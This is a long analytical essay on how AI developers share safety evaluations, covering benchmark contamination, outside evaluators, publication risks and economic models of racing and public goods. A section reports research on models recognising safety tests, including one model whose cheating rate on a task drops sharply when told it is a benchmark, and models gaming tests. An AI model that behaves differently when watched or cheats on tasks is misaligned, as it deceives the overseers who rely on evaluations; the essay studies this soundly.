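| Outside test of indirect prompt injection | Its most robust model so far | Run with the security company Gray Swan |

The prompt-injection tests are probably the same or closely related, since both companies use the abbreviation IPI for them.

The size of Astra's lead over Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench depends heavily on the measure used. The test divides an attack into 16 steps, and Anthropic reports both the steps completed and the attacks finished. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 steps, or 74 per cent. When the harness prompted it to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.6, or 79 per cent. It completed the whole attack in 54 per cent of runs. Astra scored 100 per cent, so its lead looks secure, but the gap could be 21 points or 46, depending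 on which Mythos 5.1 score is used.

ExploitGym's scores depend partly on which AI model judges the attacks. Anthropic had each model judge its own attacks, so a lenient model would score higher than an equally skilled but stricter one. A developer that used the same judge for every model might rank the models differently.

Anthropic also retired CyberGym, and OpenAI retired two of its own prompt-injection tests, because the tests had become too easy. A developer should check whether a test is still hard enough for its model before spending weeks setting it up.

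### Reusing the design of a trial

Another developer can reuse the written protocol of a trial with human volunteers, although running the trial involves much more than software. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices to attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), which was not a statistically significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

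The result applies to models from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026. Other developers can still reuse the design, and they can use the low completion rate to plan their own trials. If a new model doubled that rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, around four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. A developer repeating the trial would do better to choose an outcome that more novices achieve, such as success at individual tasks, or to give participants more time.

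A developer that repeats the study needs to test a new internet-only group as well as a group with AI. Reusing the original internet group's results would save half the cost, but the comparison would be unreliable because the new volunteers might be more skilled and the internet has changed since the first study.

Anthropic's system card describes another design that other developers could copy. The consultancy Frontier Design Group paired each of five biologists with PhDs with a specialist in using AI, and gave each team the model and 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell these teams' plans from the others, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Because the task was to protect crops, Anthropic could publish the outline without describing how to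 make a weapon. With only five teams, though, one unusually good biologist could change the result.

Anthropic also published the scale its experts use to rate a model's help with weapons scenarios. It runs from 0, for nothing beyond a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Any developer can adopt the scale, but experts using it may still score the same model differently. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

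### Evaluators who work with several companies

Companies can also share tests by letting others run them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in one factual accuracy test, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

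This spared both companies the work of preparing their tests for outsiders to use. It also gave each company results from a tester with no reason to favor its models, although a rival might have reason to judge them harshly. Each company knew its own models best, so it may have drawn out less of what the other's could do. Some of the tooling later became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic had used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI before releasing it.

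Outside specialists carry methods between companies more regularly. Gray Swan tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection for OpenAI and ran its automated attacker against Fable 5.1 for Anthropic. If its contracts allow, Gray Swan can use what it learns about one company's safeguards to design better tests for the other.

METR used to make short visits, but its role is now closer to that of an employee. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access to the model, its scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to questions and an interview with a researcher. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also said that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy.

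In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine agreed areas. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

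METR now works inside both companies, so its staff can see which tests work better in practice than their published descriptions suggest. They can also tell whether a low score comes from the model or from poor elicitation, which is hard to judge from a system card. The main disadvantage is that a third company benefits only from what METR can publish or apply without breaking a confidence. Even in its short assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR relied partly on a source it could not disclose.

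### Who pays, and who should build the tests

Governments, charities and AI companies have all paid for shared tests, though the sums for upkeep are small. AISI created Inspect and has contracted Arcadia to manage Inspect Evals since January 2025. By autumn 2025, Arcadia had delivered work worth about £110,000. It then asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, but received enough for 1.2 because of budget limits and a new tax requirement. Individual grant-makers on the funding site Manifund provided a further $50,000 to cover the gap. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers.

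Arcadia does not mention any money from AI developers in its account of its budget, although the collection is meant partly for technical teams testing their own models. Companies have contributed in other ways. Anthropic paid for Petri's early development through its fellowship programme, and staff at three competing developers helped create ExploitGym.

A company that builds a test may favour its own models, even unintentionally. Anthropic gave this as its reason for handing Petri, its AI test tool, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. It wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. Mitchell (2026) reported the move in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

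*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, treats this conflict of interest as one of several factors to weigh. It sets out four ways to develop an evaluation, and the shared tools provide examples of each.

| Who develops the evaluation | A close example |
|---|---|
| A government body | AISI's original work on Inspect |
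| A government body with a contractor | Arcadia's management of Inspect Evals |
| An outside organisation with a grant | The volunteer groups that Open Philanthropy supported |
| An AI company | Anthropic's development of Petri |

Thurnherr and colleagues would choose who develops a test in two steps, using nine criteria. One step identifies who is able to develop it, and the other who is suitable. A test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons, for example, might need secret information that only a government has. A company might be best able to test how its model behaves inside its own systems, but its interest in the result would make it less suitable. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend a market of outside developers, supported by public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and help in arranging access to companies.

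The proposal is about who should develop a test, but the history of Inspect Evals suggests that a shared test also needs someone to repair it for as long as others rely on it. A government could include several years of maintenance in the original contract, which would cost little compared with having every user repeat the same checks.

### From running a test to changing a decision

Download counts are weak evidence of a test's effect on safety, because a student can install Cybench out of curiosity and an automated system may download it every night. Evidence that a named organisation ran the test is better. Michael Schmatz of AISI said in a statement supporting Arcadia's funding request that CAISI based its own version of Cybench on the public one. Arcadia collected such statements to raise money, so they are likely to be favourable, but this one is specific enough to check.

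A developer may run a shared test without the result directly affecting a release. Arcadia reports that organisations use the collection to check that their equipment works before a testing exercise, or to make sense of a surprising result. These uses can prevent mistakes.

Anthropic's system card shows more clearly which tests matter. Mythos 5.1's VCT score supported the judgement that the model might significantly help people make known biological weapons. But Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having that ability and kept the corresponding safeguards, so a somewhat lower score would probably have changed nothing. To assess AI research ability, Anthropic did not run its older automated tests, because recent models had already beaten the best human results. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, and partly on the index it had adapted from Epoch.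 Epoch's method is therefore one of the few shared methods with a stated role in a threshold decision, although here it supported a conclusion Anthropic had reached on other grounds.

Cybersecurity provides the strongest evidence. Anthropic added measures to block harmful uses of Mythos 5.1 because the model did so well in cyber evaluations. Anthropic reports four of these evaluations, of which two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, are public and two are its own. The model did well on all four, so it is impossible to tell whether the public tests alone would have led to the same safeguards.

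A shared test can also lead developers to build a better one. Because Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI built a harder version, which informed its Critical rating.

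## What publication does to a test

A test loses its value once models can do everything in it, even if its owner never publishes it. Publication can make a test lose its value sooner, because the questions can get into training data, developers can train models to do well on it, and models can learn to recognise it. Some tests also contain knowledge that would be dangerous to release.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

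The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of 500 problems, each based on a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It writes a fix and passes if the project's automatic checks succeed. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and tracking this kind of skill was part of its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to stop too.

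OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many problems were unfair. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The checks often required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the bug report never mentioned. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room for real improvement.

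The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the project's release notes. The checks required that parameter, but the bug report did not ask for it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem and could change tactics as it went. One AI judge rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

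This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published examples without a rate, so the effect on scores is unclear. It also doesn't prove that the models saw the material because the test was published. The bug reports and fixes were on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, before anyone made them into a test. A secret test built from the same material would have had much the same problem.

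Brand and Denain, who reviewed the test for Epoch AI, had already called the contamination risk high, though they also considered the test one of the best public ones for coding agents. Epoch had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were faulty, while the 82 that OpenAI found make up 16.4 per cent. Epoch's page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now marks it as "Flawed". When Epoch runs the test, it blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history, where a model could look up the human fix.

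OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks too, as it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Researchers working with AI investigators judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of these faults, not contamination.

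These audits required access to the tasks, the checks and the reference solutions. Access also let METR (2026) ask four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that had passed the automatic checks, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Publication probably shortened the useful life of both tests, but it also let people discover that the tests had been faulty from the start.

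### How much memory adds to a score

One way to measure contamination is to write new questions that closely match the public ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems in the style of a well-known set of school arithmetic questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

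Newer tests can have this comparison built in. According to the software company Tessl, SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in public, held-out and commercial sets, with 1,134 outside the public set. A lower score on the hidden tasks could mean contamination, or those tasks could be harder. An older model can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a model trained before the test came out scores 40 per cent on the public tasks and 35 on the hidden ones. The public tasks then seem to be about 5 points easier. If a newer model scores 80 and 65, its gap is 15 points, and roughly 10 of those may come from exposure to the public tasks. This is only an estimate, since the difference in difficulty could change as models improve.

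An inflated score can change a safety decision. Suppose the invented developer Larch has 200 virology questions, and its framework requires stronger safeguards when a model gets 60 per cent right. Its new model would get 52 per cent on questions it had never seen. But 60 of the questions have leaked into its training data, and it gets 95 per cent of those right:

(140 × 0.52 + 60 × 0.95) / 200 = 64.9 per cent

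The model is now above the threshold, although its real ability is below it. A leak of 38 questions would have been enough.

Larch would spend money on safeguards that its framework does not yet require. That is the safer kind of mistake, but once staff know the questions have leaked, they have an excuse to dismiss a high score, including one from a later model that really is dangerous.

With tests of safeguards, the mistake goes the other way. Suppose Larch tests its model on 500 harmful requests from a public set and requires it to refuse 95 per cent. The model's training included those requests, so it refuses 490 of them, or 98 per cent, but it refuses only 80 per cent of new requests on the same subjects. If users send 10,000 of these new requests, Larch expects the model to answer 200, but it answers 2,000.

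Adding some new requests to the test helps less if Larch reports only a combined score. If the model refused 392 of 400 old requests and 80 of 100 new ones, the combined rate would be 94.4 per cent, and Larch might decide that a little more training would fix the problem. It would learn much more by reporting the two groups separately.

### Training towards a test

Repeated use can make a test's scores misleading even if the developer never sees the questions. Suppose a developer, Larch, trains 20 versions of a model, all of which would get 50 per cent on an unlimited supply of questions. It runs each version on the same 100 secret questions, and the test's owner tells it only the totals. Chance alone gives each total a standard deviation of 5 points. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 59 per cent on average. Larch keeps that version and announces a gain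 of 9 points, although the version is no better than the others.

The more often a developer runs a test and adjusts its model afterwards, the less useful the test becomes. If twenty companies each ran it once and changed nothing in response, they would do it no harm. A test is therefore non-rival when developers use it to measure a finished model, but much less so when they use it to choose between models or guide training.

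Developers have strong reasons to use tests in the second way. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and finds that commercial competition often puts record scores ahead of broader social concerns. It also lists gaming of results as a systemic problem. The rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores could partly reflect training aimed at that kind of task, alongside real progress, but the scores alone cannot separate the two.

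Some people who work on AI safety oppose public tests of dangerous abilities because a developer could use a test meant as a warning to build the ability it measures. If the developer can easily rerun the test after each change, it can keep the changes that raise the score. These critics would at least want test owners to prevent AI companies from running such tests themselves.

The usual objection to a secret test is that outsiders cannot check it. If its owner announced that a model was safe, the public would have to trust questions and marking rules it could not read. A developer whose model failed would have the same problem. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and the test still contained at least 82 serious flaws. A secret test would probably contain some too, and fewer people would be looking for them.

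I would not treat all capability tests alike here.

The objection is strongest for an automatic test of an ability that developers could not otherwise measure. It is weak for a laboratory trial with 153 volunteers, because nobody could repeat the trial after every change to a model. It also applies less to tests of safeguards. If a public set of harmful requests leads developers to train their models to refuse them, the test has done some good, provided the models also refuse harmful requests outside the set.

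### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to a 3 December news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answer the testers seem to want. Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

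OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. It compared their decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, contrary to the obvious fear that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

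Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect. Success rates rose when the stated purpose was correct and fell when it was false. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work.

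A small experiment on Anthropic's models gave a more worrying result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat, and added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. A developer who saw only the 7 per cent figure would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating rate without the line by a factor of almost five.

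These two results seem to conflict, but the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked the same way as Hsu and Arnesen's statements of purpose. The two results also came from different models. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

Publication could make it easier for models to recognize a test, because papers and sample transcripts show them what tests look like. But models can also recognize a test by its unrealistic data or tools, which a secret test can have too. To isolate the effect of publication, researchers could compare how often models recognize published scenarios as tests with how often they recognize equally realistic new ones.

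Developers can respond by relying more on what models do outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and it has started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. This may give OpenAI better evidence, but the records of real use are private, so rivals cannot reuse them as they could a published test. If models keep getting better at recognizing tests, developers will be able to share less of the evidence that matters for safety decisions.

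### Dangerous content

Some tests are unsuitable for publication even if no model is trained on them. Bengio and colleagues point out that testing for certain dangerous abilities may require asking a model to perform dangerous tasks, including some involved in weapons development. A full record of such a test would include the model's best answers and an expert's corrections, which could help someone build the weapon.

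Publication could also undo the protection that comes from filtering training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A public answer key would add some of that knowledge to the text that developers collect for training. A model trained on that text would learn something hazardous, and its test score would be inflated.

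The risk of publishing a test depends on which parts are released. A scale for rating answers, or a rule for splitting volunteers into groups, would hardly help an attacker, while worked solutions may help a lot. Test software falls in between. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use shared evaluation tools to improve a system's harmful abilities, and try to limit this by focusing on tests relevant to safety. Once a dangerous answer is published, the test's owner cannot take it back, though the owner can replace questions that have leaked into training data.

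### Ways to publish part of a test

Owners can share a test in several ways without releasing all of it, but each way has drawbacks for developers who want to adopt the test and critics who want to check it.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What adopters lose | What critics lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | Contamination and dangerous content | The ability to run the test themselves and study failures | Any direct check on the questions and marking |
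| Marker strings in public files | Accidental training on intact copies | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, though they must trust developers to filter |
| Regularly renewed items | Memory of old items | Easy comparison with earlier scores | A fixed record of progress |
| Access for vetted users | Wide circulation, including of dangerous content | Time, and possibly all access for small developers | Access, or the freedom to publish what they find |
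| Published method, private items | Contamination and dangerous content | A ready-made test and comparable scores | The means to check a particular result |

Keeping a test secret is difficult because testing a company's closed model normally requires sending the questions to that company's servers, where they could end up in later training data. The test's owner therefore needs either a promise that the company will not keep the questions or a neutral place to run the test. Abbas and colleagues found that owners of private test sets all use different restrictions, which makes it difficult to include those sets in a shared collection. They propose a central, trusted procedure for storing and using the sets.

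A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique run of characters that a test's owner puts in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included at least one of the files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for these strings, along with password protection for files posted online. Neither helps when someone discusses a question on a forum or translates it without copying the string. Marker strings also depend entirely on developers' cooperation, but adding one takes so little effort that there is little reason to leave it out.

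Replacing test items deals with memorization more directly. OpenAI did this when it replaced ExploitBench with 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser engine. New items take a lot of work to make, so fresh sets tend to be small, which makes their scores imprecise, as with Cybench's 39 challenges. A test's owner could keep some old items so that new scores can be compared with earlier ones, but those items are the most likely to have leaked.

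New items also need to come from a source that models have not already seen. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE, a coding test from Datacurve, has 113 tasks in five programming languages and draws them from private code. That avoids the problem with old GitHub fixes, which models may have already seen, at least until people share the tasks and solutions.

Vetting suits dangerous material best, because a government or a nonprofit can check who is asking and why. Vetting also turns the test into a club good, available only to approved members. If the owner admits only large developers and their contractors, the people most likely to criticise the test will never see it.

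Publishing only the method is often the best option for biological tests. Another developer can copy the design of Anthropic's crop-disease exercise and invent its own disease. But the two developers' scores would not be comparable, since one disease may be much harder to plan for than the other.

Test owners can make secret questions easier to trust by publishing more about them. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail: the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the checks, tests for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset. Outside auditors could prepare most of this for a secret set without releasing the questions. Epoch AI has begun to review tests more systematically through an initiative called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

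Several of these remedies work well together. A test's owner could publish the method and a practice set, keep the scored items secret, and limit how often each developer may submit a model. When it replaced the scored items, it could publish the old ones so that critics could look for errors and recalculate past results, although these checks would come a year or so after the decisions. Even late publication is too risky for items that could help someone make a weapon, so vetted reviewers would have to check those instead.

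## What economic theory predicts about sharing safety work

Keeping a published test useful costs its owner money, but much of the benefit goes to other developers. Economic theory predicts that companies in this position will publish less than would be best for them as a group.

### When publishing pays

Suppose a developer can pay a cost c to create and publish a safety method. The method is worth v to each of n developers, including the publisher, which also gains a private benefit b, such as a better reputation. The publisher counts only its own gains, so it goes ahead if

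v + b > c

The developers as a group gain if

nv + b > c

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larch, could create and publish a method for $4 million. The method would be worth $2 million to each of five developers, including Larch, which would get no other benefit from it. Larch would lose $2 million by publishing, so it doesn't, even though the method would be worth $10 million to the five developers together. None of the other four will pay for it either, because each faces the same loss. With 20 developers, the method would be worth $40 million in total, but Larch would still receive only $2 million of that.

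Reputation, a subsidy or a legal duty can change Larch's decision, if it is large enough. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| What changes | Larch's result if it publishes | Its result if it doesn't | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | 0 | Don't publish |
| A gain in reputation worth 3 | +1 | 0 | Publish |
| A subsidy of 2.5 | +0.5 | 0 | Publish |
| A legal duty, with a fine of 5 and a 30% chance of enforcement | −2 | −1.5 | Don't publish |
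| The same duty with a fine of 10 | −2 | −3 | Publish |

A fine as low as the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53 would not change Larch's decision, even if enforcement were certain. SB 53 requires companies to publish frameworks, not test methods, but a duty to publish methods would have the same weakness. A duty also does not guarantee quality, because Larch could comply with a bare outline that is almost useless to anyone else.

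The formula often overstates the case for publishing because it omits the option of building a method and keeping it private. Suppose another method, again worth $2 million to Larch, costs $1.5 million to build and $0.3 million more to publish, since staff have to tidy the code and remove dangerous items. Under the formula, Larch should publish, because $2 million exceeds the total cost of $1.8 million. But Larch gains $0.5 million by keeping the method private and only $0.2 million by publishing it. Once a developer has a method, publishing is worthwhile for it only if b exceeds the cost of publishing, and b can be negative if the method helps a rival catch up.

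A company with an unusually large stake may publish regardless of what the others do. If the $4 million method were worth $5 million to Larch alone, Larch would pay for it and the other four would benefit without paying. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could play this role in AI safety.

The outcome can be worse if all five have a large stake. Each would be willing to pay $4 million for a benefit of $5 million, but would rather somebody else paid. If they cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each publishes only about 5 per cent of the time, and there is a 76 per cent chance that nobody does. They would gain more from an agreement about whose turn it is to publish than from a subsidy.

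### One good test and one careless developer

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that public goods differ in how individual contributions combine. Economists had traditionally added the contributions up. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so a single contribution can be enough for everyone. For a weakest-link good, only the smallest counts, as with a sea wall that neighbours build in sections.

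Suppose five developers put 9, 6, 5, 4 and 1 units of effort into safety. The sum is 25, the best shot is 9 and the weakest link is 1. If the most careful developer raises its effort from 9 to 12, the sum rises to 28 and the best shot to 12, but the weakest link is still 1.

An evaluation method is close to a best-shot good. Once someone has published an excellent virology test, mediocre ones add little. Protection from catastrophe is closer to a weakest-link good, because everyone suffers if the least careful developer's model helps someone start a pandemic. One good evaluation can therefore serve the whole industry without making it much safer.

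Free riding should affect the two kinds of good differently. If everyone else contributes 6 units to a weakest-link good, a person who gives 5 reduces the level everyone receives to 5, so nobody can shirk and still benefit from the others' higher contributions. With a best-shot good, everyone except the largest contributor can stop contributing and lose nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using players who took turns. Free riding was least for weakest-link goods and greatest for best-shot goods, as the theory predicts.

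That is mildly encouraging for industry safety, but only if developers broadly agree about the danger. A company that thinks an AI-assisted pandemic is far-fetched has little reason to match other developers' safety efforts, however much they spend.

Industry safety is only partly a weakest-link good, because every developer adds to the total risk. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a careless fifth has a 10 per cent chance, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or 13.5 per cent. If a published method halves the risk at all four careful companies, the total falls to 11.8 per cent. If only the careless company adopts it, the total falls to 8.7 per cent. The careful companies are probably the most likely to adopt the method, so the benefit of publishing it depends heavily on persuading or compelling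 the careless one to use it.

### Cooperation between two companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, treats responsible development as a collective action problem. Every company would prefer all of them to take care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. The paper assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and, for simplicity, that companies care only about profit.

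The same reasoning applies to sharing safety methods. Suppose two companies, Larch and one other, can each publish a method that costs the publisher 3 and is worth 2 to each company. Larch gains 1 if both publish, loses 1 if only Larch publishes, gains 2 if only the other company publishes, and gains nothing if neither does.

| | The rival publishes | The rival doesn't publish |
|---|---|---|
| Larch publishes | 1 | −1 |
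| Larch doesn't publish | 2 | 0 |

Both companies would get 1 if both published and 0 if neither did. But Larch gets 1 more by holding back, whatever its rival does. If Larch believes its rival will publish with probability p, it expects 2p − 1 from publishing and 2p from holding back, so trusting its rival more would not make publishing the better choice.

Now suppose that customers punish a company that holds back when its rival has published, reducing its payoff by 1.5. The expected payoff from holding back is then 0.5p, so Larch publishes if 2p − 1 > 0.5p, or p > 2/3. Larch's decision now depends on how much it trusts its rival to publish.

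Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, gain a lot if they all cooperate, lose little if they cooperate when others don't, gain little by exploiting a cooperative rival, and lose a lot if no one cooperates. Market pressure, liability and regulation work by changing these payoffs. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, have not abandoned safety.

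Self-regulation has a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and helps their operators share good practice. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme more highly, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions.

The analysis is pessimistic in treating companies as if they meet only once, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate. But it also assumes, optimistically, that each company can see whether the other has cooperated. Askell and colleagues accept that unclear agreements would make this harder to judge, and many safety frameworks are unclear in this way. If a rival has promised stronger safeguards at "meaningful uplift", Larch may never know whether the rival has kept its promise.

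### Races to build AI first

Race models describe how much safety companies will give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

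A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, safety is 2/5 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The formulas for the other cases give the following results, all with μ = 2.

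| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, less enmity always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* relies partly on the enmity result to argue that joint safety work would reduce hostility between companies.

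That paper, from 2025, also expects companies that work together to gain a stake in each other's standards.

Teams in the model take more risks when they know more about capabilities, because a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut back on safety. This result is more awkward for anyone who wants developers to publish test results, because system cards reveal this kind of information.

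*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. It finds that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model, two firms can change speed at any time while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability goes above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can restrain themselves. In between, either outcome is possible.

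The results differ because the two economic models make different assumptions about timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other and can react. Real developers release AI models every few months and follow each other's releases closely, so the second assumption seems more realistic and the case for openness about internal AI models seems stronger.

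Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the pressure to race in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, when three companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. The starting figures come from an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts.

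Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a company accepts it. Under a common rule, the delay must lower cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risks, by 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of that reduction, 0.0025 reflects impatience, 0.005 reflects harm to the other companies, and 0.075 reflects the chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving early.

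If every company immediately published all its capability findings, the race in Gan's model would disappear, since no company could get ahead. This result concerns capability research, and publishing a safety test would not have the same effect. In practice, publication would also come late, leave out private work and reach foreign rivals.

A leader may even do better by withholding some discoveries at first. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing some technical knowledge in return for a laggard's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. The leader can make that trade only with knowledge it has not already shared.

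### How sharing can backfire

A shared safeguard may make companies feel safer and use a model more, a response economists call risk compensation. If the safeguard cuts the risk from each use by 30 per cent and companies increase use by 50 per cent, total risk rises by 5 per cent (0.70 × 1.50 = 1.05).

In this example, sharing backfires once activity grows by more than 43 per cent, since 1/0.70 is about 1.43. A safeguard that cuts risk by 10 per cent backfires after growth of only 11 per cent, while one that cuts it by 90 per cent still helps unless activity grows tenfold. Small improvements are therefore the most worrying. The extra activity also has benefits, so a society might accept 5 per cent more minor accidents for 50 per cent more use, but that trade is much harder to defend when the accident is a pandemic.

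*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows how competition can produce this outcome. In the model, two states race to use a dangerous technology, and their knowledge grows over time. Each can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

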